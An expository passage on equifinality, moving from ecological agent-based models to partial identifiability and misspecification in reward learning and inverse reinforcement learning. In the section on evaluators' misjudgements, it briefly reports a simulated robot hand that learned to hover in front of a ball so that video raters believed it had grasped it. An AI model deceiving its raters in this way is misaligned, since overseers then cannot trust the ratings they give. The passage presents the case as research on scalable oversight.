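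We can't tell from the patterns whether lynx also keep their direction. If every parameter set was equally credible beforehand, the share that passes under each rule approximates the probability of the data under that rule, so the odds shift by a factor of 18/11, or about 1.6, towards the rule that includes direction. Even that small shift depends on the range of values the modellers chose to try. For the last rule, 1,535 parameter sets passed. Kramer-Schadt and colleagues call such a result a "cloud" of parameter sets and accept it as uncertainty that the current data can't reduce.

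### Predictions the model was not built to make

Once a modeller has used a pattern to design or calibrate a model, reproducing that pattern is weaker evidence that the model's mechanisms are right. Secondary predictions avoid this problem because they concern things the modeller didn't use to build or calibrate the model. The model has to be detailed enough to make them. A forest model made of patches that switch stages on a timetable cannot predict the ages of individual trees, while the beech model tracks the age and size of every tree in the canopy.

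Rademacher, Neuert and colleagues (2001), in *Was charakterisiert Buchenurwälder?* (What characterises virgin beech forests?), examined the model's predictions about the ages of canopy trees and the location of "giants", trees more than 300 years old or of the largest size. Trees of very different ages stood side by side in the simulated canopy. Simulated giants were on average about 30 metres from the nearest other giant, and 80% had another within about 40 metres. Grimm and colleagues report that these predictions agreed well with observations of real forests. They treat this agreement as evidence of structural realism, meaning that the model's parts and processes correspond to those of the real system.

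Some of these numbers are better evidence than others. If trees were scattered completely at random, at a density that put the nearest neighbour 30 metres away on average, 75% of them would have another within 40 metres. The simulated figure of 80% is close to that, so it is better evidence for the number of giants (just under three per hectare) than for any process that spaces them out. The number of giants also depends partly on a parameter, because in the standard version of the model canopy trees start to die of old age at 300 years. The mix of ages in the canopy is harder to match by accident, because it depends on how often gaps open and which trees fill them, and a forester needs the model to get those processes right.

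### Tolerances, late choices and missing rivals

Someone has to decide how closely a model's output must match each pattern. In the bear example, filters that each passed 60% of the sets would have left 43 of them, and filters that each passed 30% would have left one or two. The number of surviving sets therefore depends as much on the chosen tolerances as on the bears.

Strict tolerances can also reject the true parameters. For distance travelled, Kramer-Schadt and colleagues accepted a parameter set if the observed value lay within one standard deviation of the simulated mean. If simulated distances follow a normal distribution, the observed value will fall outside that range about a third of the time even when the parameters are correct. Five independent filters like this would reject the true parameters in about 85% of cases.

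Topping, Dalkvist and Grimm (2012), in *Post-Hoc Pattern-Oriented Testing and Tuning of an Existing Large Model*, set even tighter limits. They adjusted 17 parameters of a field vole simulation, and parts of its code, until the results matched several sets of field data. Three of the targets, from a study in Finland in 1968, were the density of females and the sex ratio on two dates, and the simulation had to match each to within 2%. If biologists catch 200 voles, the standard error of the proportion of females is about 3.5 percentage points, so a 2% tolerance makes sense only for much larger samples. Topping and colleagues warn against over-fitting to patterns when the field studies lack detail about what caused those patterns.

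They also took care to avoid redundant patterns. Once a model matches the density of females and the sex ratio, the density of males follows by arithmetic, so matching it tests nothing new. The same problem affects a more recent method. Choi, Crooks and colleagues (2024), in *Addressing equifinality in agent-based modeling*, attribute some equifinality to data lumped into coarse areas. Working in stages, they calibrated a simulation of people walking indoors using the number of grid cells each person crossed, the number of people in each small cell over time, and the number in each larger cell. To avoid over-fitting, they then chose parameter combinations that also did well on test data.

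The number of cells crossed adds information because a person who paces inside one large cell and a person who stands still there produce the same coarse counts but cross different numbers of small cells. The coarse counts add much less, because if each large cell is made up of four small ones, a model that matches the fine counts must also match the coarse counts. The three outcomes therefore provide closer to two independent tests than three.

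Choosing patterns after seeing the results weakens a test more than using redundant patterns does. Suppose a wrong model has a 45% chance of reproducing any given pattern. If the modeller names five independent patterns in advance, the model will pass all of them 1.8% of the time. If she instead checks 20 such patterns and reports five that matched, she will find at least five matches about 98% of the time. Few modellers would do this deliberately, but Gallagher and colleagues note that researchers tend to pick familiar patterns, and a modeller usually knows which patterns her model reproduces well. Naming the patterns and criteria beforehand, as Railsback and Harvey did, is the obvious remedy, but it works only if the modeller also reports the failures.

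A failure can be hard to interpret even when the modeller reports it openly. In a companion study, *Population-level analysis and validation of an individual-based cutthroat trout model*, Railsback, Harvey and colleagues (2002) found that their model did not reproduce how much the numbers in each age class varied in the field. They suggested that the sites differed, that real predation was more random than the model assumed, or that the field study had misjudged the ages of its fish. Any of these may be true, but if modellers can attribute every failure to the data or the site, they can no longer use the patterns to reject mechanisms, so such explanations need their own tests.

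Patterns can only help choose among theories that someone has written down. Railsback and Harvey compared three rules, two of which ignored either food or danger. Other rules that combine food and danger might also have passed all six tests, just as a program found a dozen different rules that fitted the Artificial Anasazi. Even within the expected maturity rule, the tests only loosely constrain the 90-day horizon. With a horizon of 10 days, trout choose almost as they would under the survival rule, but extending the horizon beyond 90 days makes little difference to their choices.

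The six patterns therefore support some parts of the theory better than others. Any rival theory that passes them must also make trout accept more danger when food is scarce, even if the ranking of places by food and by safety stays the same. This gives good reason to believe that trout weigh the risk of starving later against the danger now. The patterns provide much less evidence for the particular formula. *Tests of theory for diel variation in salmonid feeding activity* later tested the theory on new behaviour by letting simulated fish choose when to feed as well as where, so that a place too dangerous by day could still be worth using at night.

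## Different rewards that produce the same behaviour

The trout tests gave good support to one part of a theory but little to another. If we know the planner, we can work out in advance which parts of a learned reward the data can never determine. We assume for now that we do, so the reward function is the only unknown. Unknown human biases would make the problem harder.

Suppose a person can take a safe action, which is worth 4 to her, or a risky action, which leads to outcome X or outcome Y with equal chance. She keeps taking the risky action. She might value X at 10 and Y at 0, or X at 0 and Y at 10. The risky action is worth 5 on average in either case, so both rewards explain her choice equally well, however often she repeats it.

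In *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2023) call this situation partial identifiability, meaning that even unlimited data of a given kind leave several reward functions possible. It is a case of equifinality in which the planner is held fixed.

The ambiguity is harmless if a robot makes this decision for her at the same odds, because the risky action is best under both rewards. But suppose X becomes 90% likely.

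| | Risky action when X is 50% likely | Risky action when X is 90% likely | Best action when X is 90% likely |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward 1 (X = 10, Y = 0) | 5 | 9 | Risky |
| Reward 2 (X = 0, Y = 10) | 5 | 1 | Safe |

A robot with the wrong reward would now get her either 4 when it could have got her 9, or 1 when it could have got her 4.

Asking her to compare X with Y would have immediately distinguished the two rewards. If she answers according to the Bradley-Terry formula, a gap of 10 means she names the worse outcome about once in 22,000 times. One such answer is better evidence about which reward is right than any number of choices between the safe and risky actions at even odds.

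### When ambiguity matters

Skalse and colleagues generalise this into a test. Let f be the function that takes a reward function R and returns the data it would produce in unlimited quantity. If two rewards produce the same data, they belong to the same class, and the data can show which class contains the true reward but not which member it is. Let g be the function that takes a reward function and returns whatever the developer wants to compute from it, such as the best policy. The use tolerates the ambiguity of the data if, for every pair of rewards,

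f(R₁) = f(R₂) implies g(R₁) = g(R₂)

In the example, f returns the person's choices at even odds. If g returns the best action at even odds, the condition holds, because the data already show that action. The condition fails if g returns the best action when X is 90% likely, and the two rewards in the table are a counterexample. It also fails if g returns the outcome she prefers.

The limit applies to every learning algorithm, because anything computed from the data is at least as ambiguous as the data. An algorithm may still pick one reward from a class, but the choice comes from a built-in bias, such as one towards simpler rewards, and not from anything the person did.

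One counterexample can show that a use of a learned reward is unsafe, but to show that it is safe, a developer has to know the whole class of rewards that produce the same data. Skalse and colleagues therefore describe each class by the changes one can make to a reward without changing the data. *On Generalizing Preference-based Reinforcement Learning to Multi-Objective Problems* (2026) takes the same approach to comparisons with four possible answers. It first finds the rewards that produce the same comparisons, then examines which guarantees still hold.

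### Three ways to change a reward

R(s, a, s′) is the reward a person gets when she takes action a in state s and ends up in state s′. Each step of delay multiplies the value of a reward by a discount factor γ, between 0 and 1.

Positive scaling multiplies every reward by the same positive number. If the outcomes and the safe payment are worth 20, 0 and 8 instead of 10, 0 and 4, the best action stays the same. But a person who chooses with some randomness would behave differently. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, doubling a reward gap of 1 raises the chance of choosing the better option from 73% to 88%.

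Potential shaping gives every state a number Φ(s), called its potential, and changes the reward to

R₂(s, a, s′) = R₁(s, a, s′) + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

*Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) illustrates potential shaping with a choice between going straight to a destination and stopping on the way. For a numerical example, suppose a saver with a discount factor of 0.9 can have a reward of 4 now or wait a year for a reward of 5. Waiting is worth 0.9 × 5 = 4.5, so she waits. Suppose the state of waiting then has a potential of 10 and every other state has a potential of 0. Shaping adds 0.9 × 10 = 9 to the reward when she starts to wait and subtracts 10 when she is paid. The rewards for these two steps become 9 and −5, and waiting is still worth 9 + 0.9 × (−5) = 4.5.

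The first reward describes a saver who wants the money, and the second describes one who loves looking forward to it and is miserable when it arrives. The saver's decision to wait fits both. In general, shaping adds a state's potential when she enters the state and subtracts it when she leaves, and the discounting makes the two cancel exactly. Over a whole life, only the potential of the starting state remains. It is the same for every plan she could follow from there, so shaping does not change how her plans rank.

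Redistribution over successor states changes the rewards for reaching different states after an action, while keeping the action's expected reward the same. For example, if an action leads to X or Y with equal probability, swapping the rewards for reaching X and Y is a redistribution. Any change to the reward for a step that can never happen is also a redistribution, since that step adds nothing to the expected reward.

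### What demonstrations and comparisons leave open

The next table gives the main results for a single, fixed environment. A sequence here is a series of states and actions, such as one attempt at a task.

| Unlimited data of this kind | Changes to the reward that the data can't reveal |
|---|---|
| Demonstrations by someone who always acts optimally | Any change that leaves the same actions optimal |
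| Demonstrations by someone who makes random errors of a known form | Potential shaping, redistribution, and rewards for steps out of reach |
| Comparisons of complete sequences, with random errors of a known form | Potential shaping with equal potentials at all starting states, and rewards for steps out of reach |
| Comparisons of sequences of any length, with random errors of a known form | Rewards for impossible steps |
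| Comparisons of sequences of any length, without errors | Positive scaling, rewards for impossible steps and, in some environments, any change that preserves the order of rewards and keeps zero at zero |

Comparisons are much more informative than demonstrations about where the reward comes from. If the sequences can be any length, the saver could compare the single step of starting to wait with doing nothing. One reward gives that step 0 and the other gives it 9, so her choice would distinguish the two rewards, as long as she judges the step alone and not what it leads to.

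People who make errors reveal more about their rewards than people who don't. Someone who always picks the better option shows only which option is better. If their choices follow the Bradley-Terry formula, someone who picks it 73% of the time also shows that the reward gap between the options is 1, and someone who picks it 88% of the time shows a gap of 2. Skalse and colleagues caution that this result depends heavily on the precise form of the errors. If people disagree about an answer for some other reason, the gap calculated from their disagreement will be meaningless.

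When an action has uncertain results, the size of the gaps between the values of outcomes matters. Suppose error-free comparisons show that the person prefers X to the safe payment, and the safe payment to Y. Values of 10, 4 and 0 fit this ranking, and so do values of 5, 4 and 0. A risky action that gives X or Y at even odds is worth 5 in the first case and 2.5 in the second, while the safe payment is worth 4 in both, so the ranking does not settle whether she should take the risk. Skalse and colleagues found that most kinds of data other than error-free comparisons are sufficient for computing an optimal policy, provided that the environment stays the same.

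Two kinds of data can be more useful together than either alone. Her choices at even odds show that the average of X and Y is worth more than the safe payment, but not which of the two she prefers. The ranking shows that she prefers X, but we can't tell from it whether a 50% chance of X is enough to justify the risk. Together they show that she should take the risk whenever X is at least 50% likely, because making the better outcome more likely can only help. We still don't know what she should do if X is 30% likely. If X is worth 10, the risky action is then worth 3 and she should take the safe payment, but if X is worth 20, the risky action is worth 6 and she should choose it.

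The table also overstates how much developers of chat assistants can learn from their data, because the theorems assume unlimited comparisons between all possible sequences. Real comparisons cover very few of the answers a language model could write. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) notes that such data identify differences in reward only for the kinds of comparison that people made. The length and helpfulness rewards, for example, stay in the same class until people compare padded answers.

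Another gap arises because people normally compare two answers to the same question. Adding 5 to the score of every answer to one question doesn't change the differences between those scores, so the data cannot determine that constant. The constant is harmless in policy training because it cancels out of the formula for the best policy. But it can mislead a developer who compares average scores on medical and legal questions to find out which the assistant handles worse. Part of the difference between the two averages may be an accident of training, and more comparisons of the same kind would not remove it.

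### When the environment changes

A learned reward is often meant for different conditions from those that produced the data. A developer may learn it in a simulator, for example, and use it to train a robot for a real warehouse. Skalse and colleagues proved that if redistribution does not affect the data source, as is true of the usual kinds of demonstration, the data cannot limit the expected value of any action whose results have different probabilities in the new environment. For any value one chooses, some reward in the class gives the action that expected value.

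The proof comes down to solving two equations. Suppose the person's choices show that the risky action is worth exactly 5 at even odds, and let x and y be the values of X and Y. If X then becomes 51% likely and we want the risky action to be worth 0, we need

0.5x + 0.5y = 5

0.51x + 0.49y = 0

The solution is x = −245 and y = 255. A reward with these values matches every choice she made at even odds, but it gives the risky action an expected value of zero when the probability of x rises from 50% to 51%. Any other target value also has a solution, because two different sets of probabilities give independent equations.

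Few people would find those values credible. If we know that each outcome is worth between 0 and 10, the risky action must be worth between 4.9 and 5.1 when X is 51% likely. It remains the best choice under every reward in the class as long as the chance of X stays between 40% and 60%. A modest assumption about the range of rewards therefore protects against modest changes in the chance of X, but it gives no protection at 90%, because the two rewards in the first table both lie within the range.

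The condition is also all or nothing. Lazzati and Metelli (2025) criticise this in *Robustness in the Face of Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* and propose measuring the size of the loss in a given use instead. In the example, a robot that takes the risk for someone who values only Y loses 0.1 when X is 61% likely and 3 when X is 90% likely. The condition fails in both cases, but only the second loss is serious.

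Skalse and Abate describe two rewards that are equivalent on slippery ground but exact opposites on dry ground. A robot moves around a grid, and when it tries to go right on slippery ground, it slides right, diagonally up and right, or diagonally down and right, with equal probability. Its other moves slip in the same way. One reward could give 1 for each of the three results. Another could give −1 for moving straight right and 2 for each diagonal, which also averages 1. If each reward gives the opposite values for the corresponding results on the left, the robot heads right under both. On dry ground, where it always moves in the direction it intends, it should go right under the first reward and left under the second.

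Changing the discount factor causes a similar problem. The discount factor developers choose when training a policy may differ from the one behind the person's choices. With a factor of 0.5, waiting is worth 2.5 to the saver who wants the money, so she should take the 4 now. For the saver who enjoys looking forward to it, waiting is worth 9 + 0.5 × (−5) = 6.5, so she should wait. Skalse and Abate show that even a tiny difference between the two factors can reverse the choice, because the potential can be arbitrarily large. Reversals from such small differences again require extreme rewards.

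Skalse and colleagues point out that redistribution disappears if the reward depends only on the current state and action, and not on where the action leads. The ambiguity in the example remains, however. Suppose the person collects her 10 or 0 one step later, while she is in X or Y. The reward now depends only on the current state, and swapping the two values still doesn't change her choice at even odds. This agrees with *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026), in which behaviour identifies a reward that depends on state and action only up to a potential for each state. A potential of 10 in X and −10 in Y produces the swap. For someone deciding whether to take the risk, these potentials average to zero at even odds, but not when X is 90% likely.

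Data from several environments work better. If we also learn that the risky action is worth 9 to her when X is 90% likely, the equations are 0.5x + 0.5y = 5 and 0.9x + 0.1y = 9, and the only solution is x = 10 and y = 0. Three possible outcomes would require three suitably different sets of odds. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) mentions a more general proof from 2022 that a learned reward will transfer, even if the data don't identify it completely, if the transition probabilities of the environments are linearly independent (none is a weighted sum of the others).

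### The as-if defence

Economists argued for decades about whether a theory with a false mechanism is acceptable if it predicts well. Critics of the standard theory of the firm complained that business people do not calculate marginal costs and revenues as the theory assumes. Friedman (1953), in *The Methodology of Positive Economics*, replied that a theory should be judged by its predictions about the things it is meant to explain, not by whether its assumptions are realistic.

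One of Friedman's examples is an expert billiard player. We could predict the player's shots very well by supposing that he solves the equations of motion before each one. He doesn't solve them, but he plays as if he did, since otherwise he would not be an expert. Friedman argued that firms similarly behave as if they maximised their expected returns, because firms that behave very differently tend to lose money and disappear.

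The argument implies that a learned reward is good enough if it predicts people's choices, whatever they really value. This is correct for the person choosing at even odds, because a robot built on the assumption that she wants Y will serve her well even if she wants X.

Friedman qualified this view by treating the circumstances in which a formula works as part of the hypothesis itself. The formula for a body falling in a vacuum gives nearly the right time for a ball dropped from a roof, but it is badly wrong for a feather or for a ball dropped from an aeroplane at 30,000 feet. He also warned that a theory that succeeds for one purpose may not succeed for another. It might correctly predict when firms will adopt a certain system of pricing and still be a poor guide to whether a court would find evidence of a conspiracy among them.

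### The Lucas critique

By the 1970s, governments were using statistical models of the economy to compare policies. The models had a good record of forecasting a few quarters ahead. Lucas (1976), in *Econometric Policy Evaluation*, argued that this record was no evidence that they could predict the effects of a new policy. Their equations summarised how people and firms had made decisions under the old policies, and a new policy would give them reason to decide differently.

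Lucas discussed a tax credit for firms that buy equipment. Economists had estimated its effect by assuming that firms expect any tax change to be permanent, but governments often want such a credit to be temporary, so that firms bring their purchases forward. A one-year credit saves a firm much more in that year than a permanent one does. If we ignore profit taxes and use Lucas's figures of 14% a year for the cost of capital and 15% for depreciation, owning a £100 machine for a year costs a firm £29. A permanent credit of 10% reduces the machine's price to £90 and the yearly cost to £26.10, a saving of £2.90. If the credit lasts only one year, the firm pays £90 plus £12.60 for capital, and at the end of the year it has a machine worth £85, because new ones cost £100 again. The yearly cost is £17.60, a saving of £11.40.

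Lucas also considered a credit that is typically absent for five years and then available for one. He calculated that switching it on would increase investment by about 4.5 times as much as the standard method implied, partly because firms hold back while they wait for the next credit. He expected the ratio to be somewhat smaller if firms needed longer to adjust. A model could match past investment very closely and still make an error of this size, because past data may not show how firms respond to a credit they expect to lose.

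The same reasoning applies to the trade-off between inflation and unemployment, known as the Phillips curve. In Lucas's model, firms produce more when prices rise more than they expected, because they mistake part of the general rise for higher demand for their own goods. While average inflation is steady, the trade-off looks stable in the data. If a government tries to exploit it by keeping inflation permanently higher, firms come to expect the higher rate and output returns to its usual path.

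### Which argument applies

The ambiguity condition shows when each economist is right about learned rewards. Friedman is right if every reward that fits the data gives the same result for the intended use. Choosing for the person at even odds is such a use. So is choosing for her when X is 55% likely, if we know that both outcomes are worth between 0 and 10. Lucas is right if the new conditions distinguish rewards that the old conditions could not, as they do when X becomes 90% likely. Friedman could accept this, given what he wrote about feathers. But he expected experience to reveal where a formula fails, whereas a developer who knows the planner can check the ambiguity condition before deployment.

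Lucas's argument is sometimes given as a reason to learn rewards, and it is a good one if the learned reward is correct. People's behaviour depends on their circumstances, so a policy that merely copies it may fail when those circumstances change. Their values are supposed to be more stable, so a policy derived from them should adapt. But suppose the person wants X, and X becomes 90% likely. A robot that copies her old habit takes the risky action and gets her 9. A robot that has learned from the same choices that she wants Y concludes that the risky action is no longer worth taking, plays safe and gets her 4. The second robot does worse because it adapts using a reward that the data never supported over the alternative.

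Training leads a chat assistant to give answers outside the set that people compared, so developers can seldom rely on the guarantees for a fixed environment, even if the users and their questions stay the same. The as-if defence is safest when a policy stays close to the behaviour in the data, but that is also when developers gain least from a learned reward.

Finding out what people want is the purpose that tolerates the least ambiguity. Skalse and Abate distinguish it from imitation, for which the inferred preferences need not be the true ones as long as they help. If g is the person's own ranking of outcomes, a robot that has always chosen correctly for her may still be wrong about every outcome she cares about. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* makes the similar point that rewards learned from comparisons can produce useful policies without measuring anyone's welfare.

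## Mistaken assumptions about how people choose

Until now we have taken the planner as given, so only the reward was ambiguous. Researchers who study real people have to guess the planner too, and a wrong guess can make a wrong reward fit the choices perfectly.

Suppose getting up when the alarm rings causes Nora and Tom 5 units of immediate discomfort each. Nora values the productive morning that follows at 8 units, but she gives anything that comes later half its weight. Tom values the morning at 4 units and has no such bias.

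| | Getting up, judged in the morning | Getting up, judged the evening before |
|---|---|---|
| Nora (values the morning at 8, halves whatever comes later) | −5 + 8/2 = −1 | (−5 + 8)/2 = 1.5 |
| Tom (values the morning at 4, no bias) | −5 + 4 = −1 | −5 + 4 = −1 |

Both stay in bed. A researcher who assumes that people are unbiased will conclude that the morning is worth 4 to each of them. He is right about Tom but wrong about Nora, whose choice he still predicts because his mistake about her planner cancels his mistake about her reward, much as two wrong settings did in the groundwater model. Watching more mornings won't help him, because even if Nora and Tom choose with some randomness, following the Bradley-Terry formula, each of them gets up on 27% of mornings.

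The evening before, he could instead offer them a device that forces them out of bed. At that point the discomfort and the benefit are both in the future, so Nora halves both and wants the device, while Tom does not. Under the same formula, Nora accepts 82% of the time and Tom 27%. Each acceptance therefore multiplies the odds that the sleeper is like Nora rather than Tom by about 3, and three in a row multiply them by about 28.

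Nora's acceptance shows that the morning is worth more than 5 to her, but not how much more. She would make the same two choices if the morning were worth 6 and she weighted later benefits at 0.8, or if it were worth 50 and the weight were 0.05. Her responses to prices would narrow down both the value and the weight. If the device came with a fee due the next day, she should accept any fee up to 3, the difference between 8 and 5. In the morning, an immediate payment of just over 1 should get her up, so the delayed benefit counts for 4 at that moment, half of 8.

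A refusal is harder to interpret, because it depends on whether Nora can foresee her own behaviour. In the evening, Nora thinks getting up is worthwhile. If she doesn't realise she will feel differently when the alarm rings, she will expect to get up anyway and see no need for the device.

### Inferring a bias and a preference together

Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman (2015), in *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents*, wrote programs for planners of this kind and used Bayes' rule to infer preferences and biases together. They call people who foresee their own temptation sophisticated and people who don't naive. In one example, a woman sets off for a vegetarian café by the shortest route, passes a doughnut shop and goes in. In another, a woman takes a longer route that avoids the shop. They infer that the first woman is naive or chooses with a lot of randomness, and that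 the second is sophisticated. If the program also allows for ignorance, the second woman may instead have been heading for a noodle shop without knowing that it was closed.

Changing the assumption about how a person plans can reverse the preference a model infers. In a set of three walks, the walker ended up at the doughnut shop twice and at the café once. A model without the bias infers that she prefers doughnuts, while the program of Evans and colleagues gives a 59% probability that she prefers the café. That probability is only slightly better than even, and it depends on the program's prior assumption about randomness.

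Evans and colleagues also asked 120 people to explain the first two walks, and the explanations based on temptation got the highest ratings. This shows that the program's reasoning about people is roughly like ours, but not that it is right, because the walks were invented and there were no real preferences to compare against.

### What behaviour alone cannot settle

These examples consider only a few kinds of planner. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, remove that restriction. They assume that the researcher already knows what the person would do in every situation, so further observation would add nothing. They prove that for any behaviour and any reward function, some planner turns that reward into that behaviour. The proof uses a planner that ignores the reward and always outputs the behaviour in question.

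Behaviour alone therefore cannot rule out anything the person might want. Armstrong and Mindermann apply an earlier result to show that, whatever a robot does for her, there is some reward function under which it loses at least half as much as it would by making the worst possible mistake.

Preferring simpler explanations does not rule out absurd pairs of planner and reward. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces the planner and the reward, and three absurd pairs do very well by this measure.

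| Planner | Reward | What it implies about Nora |
|---|---|---|
| Outputs her actual behaviour, whatever the reward | 0 for everything | She wants nothing |
| Picks the action with the highest immediate reward | 1 for whatever she does in each situation, 0 for anything else | She wants to do exactly what she does |
| Picks the action with the lowest immediate reward | −1 for whatever she does in each situation, 0 for anything else | She dislikes everything she does, and does it for that reason |

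We can reproduce Nora's behaviour from any pair that explains it by running the planner on the reward, so no such pair can be much simpler than a description of the behaviour. But each pair in the table consists of that description plus a few lines of code, so all three are close to the minimum. This assumes a reasonable programming language, since one could invent a language in which the correct pair is a single character. Simplicity still doesn't identify the correct pair if we count the program's running time as well as its length.

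Armstrong and Mindermann also argue that the pair we would consider sensible is much more complex, because it has to specify the strength of every human bias. They present this as a conjecture, and the evidence for it is informal. It may be false, in which case the sensible pair could be among the simplest too.

That would still leave a fourth pair, which reverses the reward. Suppose Nora enjoys the discomfort of getting up (+5), hates productive mornings (−8), halves whatever comes later, and always picks the option that looks worst. In the morning, getting up looks worth 5 − 4 = 1, so she stays in bed. In the evening, the device looks worth (5 − 8)/2 = −1.5, so she accepts it. Reversing both the reward and the planner takes only a couple of minus signs, so the two accounts are about equally simple, and we can't use a preference for simplicity to determine whether Nora looks forward to productive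 mornings or dreads them.

Observing choices in more environments doesn't help either. In the previous section, choices at different odds could separate rewards because we knew the planner. The reversed Nora behaves like the original in every environment and would agree to the same fee and the same payment.

The device could still distinguish Nora from Tom because we had allowed only planners that apply one fixed weight to the future and pick the option with the higher weighted value. The restriction is sensible, and most people would make it without noticing, but we didn't infer it from anything Nora or Tom did.

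### Where the missing assumptions could come from

Armstrong and Mindermann call such restrictions normative assumptions, meaning beliefs about which rewards are plausible and what counts as roughly rational. People rely on these assumptions whenever they judge that a friend has acted against her own interests. They often agree in these judgements, so they must share many of the assumptions. Armstrong and Mindermann hope that, given a small set of them, the rest can be inferred from data.

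Knowing how a person reasons could help us infer what they want. In one example from the literature, Alice has a very strong hand at poker and calls Bob's bet. She may want his money and think, based on the cards, that she will probably win. Or she may want to flatter him by losing and think, based on his confidence, that his hand is even better. These two rewards are opposites. We could tell which one she has if we could see whether she was calculating odds or studying Bob's face, but we would have to know what her thoughts refer to, which is a hard problem in itself. In practice it would be easier to watch her play when she knows Bob's cards, though to interpret her play we would have to assume that she isn't trying to fail at her own goal.

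In *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, Tan, Carroll and colleagues (2024) suggest a more general assumption called resource rationality, which treats many biases as sensible ways of using limited time and brainpower. Habits, for instance, save people the effort of planning. This assumption makes the reversed planner implausible, because finding the worst option takes as much thought as finding the best one and gains the person nothing. But saying the person gains nothing assumes that people mostly get what they want, so resource rationality is itself a normative assumption. Armstrong and Mindermann had already considered a version of the idea, in which evolution shaped people's planning, and objected that people's goals differ from what evolution selects for.

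### Learning the planner from data

A researcher could train a neural network to imitate the planner instead of listing biases. Shah, Gundotra and colleagues (2019) tried this in *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases*, using twelve simulated people who looked for rewards in small grids. Six of them were an optimal planner and five biased ones (shortsighted or overconfident, for example), and the other six were versions of these that also made random errors. To get around the impossibility result, Shah and colleagues assumed that a person plans the same way in similar tasks. They also assumed either that they knew the true reward in some tasks or that the person was close to optimal.

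They judged each inferred reward by planning with it and measuring how much of the possible true reward the plan earned. Plans earned 67% on average when the inference assumed an optimal person, and 80% when it assumed one who makes random errors. When the planner was learned instead, plans earned 86% if training started from a near-optimal planner, and 90% if it used tasks with known rewards. But the network planned imprecisely. When the person really was optimal, inference with exact planning earned 98%, compared with 87% to 89% for the learned planners. When the same person made random errors, however, exact planning earned only 9%.

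The most instructive result came from leaving out the near-optimal start and training the planner and the reward together from scratch. Shah and colleagues tested how well each planner and reward predicted the person's actions on new grids, with the rewards in the same places but the walls moved. These are the results for the optimal person:

| Training | Actions predicted correctly on new grids | Share of possible reward earned |
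|---|---|---|
| Starts from a near-optimal planner | 63.6% | 88.5% |
| Starts from scratch | 72.4% | 2.6% |

The pair that predicted behaviour better had an almost worthless reward, so a researcher who chose between the two pairs by their accuracy on new grids would have picked the wrong one. The reward learned from scratch earned the same 2.6% for all twelve simulated people, whatever their biases, possibly because the network learned to predict actions without using the reward. That would make the network a practical example of the planner that outputs the person's behaviour regardless of what she wants.

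### When the evaluator misjudges what happened

People who rate an AI system's behaviour can also be wrong about what it did. *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (Lang and Forré, 2025) recalls a 2017 simulation in which a robot hand was supposed to grasp a ball. Some evaluators, who watched on video, believed the hand had grasped the ball when it was only in front of it, and gave a good rating. Training on such ratings teaches the robot to place its hand in front of the ball instead of grasping it.

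Lang and Forré propose to assign the rating to what the evaluator believed. They describe each episode by features, such as "the hand grasps the ball", and suppose that

rating = sum over features of (how strongly the evaluator believes the feature is present) × (how much she values it)

If we know she believed that the hand had grasped the ball, a rating of 1 shows that she values grasping at 1, and the robot should learn to grasp. This works only if her beliefs vary enough. If she believed in every video that the ball was both grasped and undamaged, we could learn only the total value of the two features from her ratings, not how she would feel about a ball that the hand had grasped and crushed. Lang and Forré call a belief model complete if it leaves no such ambiguity for any combination of features that can occur.

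Nobody has an exact list of the features people think in. Lang and Forré prove that a different belief model can replace the true one if it is complete and can represent every set of values and ratings that the true one allows. They suggest building such a model from the internal features of a large AI model, but their work is theoretical and includes no experiments. Their method also requires information about the evaluator's beliefs from a source other than the ratings, since a good rating for hovering could come from an evaluator who was deceived by the camera angle or from one who likes to see robots hover.

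### How much damage a small error does

No model of human choice will be exactly right, so it matters whether a small error in the model leads to a small or a large error in the inferred reward. Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022), in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, found that either can happen. They constructed hypothetical people whose behaviour differs arbitrarily little from the assumed model, but whose inferred reward is very wrong. The behaviour differs only at the exact actions that appear in the data, which is unlikely to be true of a real bias.

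Hong and colleagues proved that, for people who meet certain conditions, the expected squared error in the reward is at most proportional to the error in the planner. The main condition is, roughly, that making an option more rewarding never makes the person less likely to choose it. The guarantee can be very weak, however. For example, a shortsighted person might have five possible actions, rewards of at most 1 and a discount factor of 0.89, while the researcher assumes a discount factor of 0.9. The theorem then limits the planner error only to about 9 on the scale they use, whereas modelling a perfectly predictable person as choosing among the five actions at random would be an error of 1.6.

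Hong and colleagues' experiments are more encouraging. Ten people tried to land a spacecraft on a pad in a game, and many misjudged gravity and crashed before reaching a pad off to the side. The researchers tried to infer the pad's position from the players' behaviour. Their error in locating the pad shrank steadily as they moved the assumed planner from near-optimal play towards an imitation of the real players. But the unknown reward was a single number, which leaves little room for the ambiguities discussed in this section.

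Skalse and Abate (2022), in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, worked out exactly which mistakes each standard planner tolerates, given unlimited data. The planner that assumes people are optimal tolerates none. The Boltzmann planner, which generalises the Bradley-Terry formula, assumes that people make random errors and is safer. With it, the learned reward still has the right best policy as long as the person chooses the best action more often than any other. Nora fails this condition, because she stays in bed on 73% of mornings although getting up is better for her by her own undistorted values. To rank all policies correctly, not just identify the best one, the researcher can be wrong only about how random the person is.

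Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, measure the error in an inferred reward on a scale from 0, for rewards that rank all policies alike, to 1, for opposite rewards. Under either assumption, even the tiniest mistake about the discount factor, or about the probabilities in the environment, can produce an error of about 0.5. They also criticise how Hong and colleagues measure error, because the numerical distance between two tiny rewards is small even if they rank all policies in opposite order.

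As with the saver in the previous section, tiny mistakes do this much damage only when the learned reward is extreme. Skalse and Abate acknowledge that ruling out such rewards might avoid some of their negative results, if the true reward isn't ruled out too. This partly reconciles their results with those of Hong and colleagues, whose experiments allowed very few rewards.

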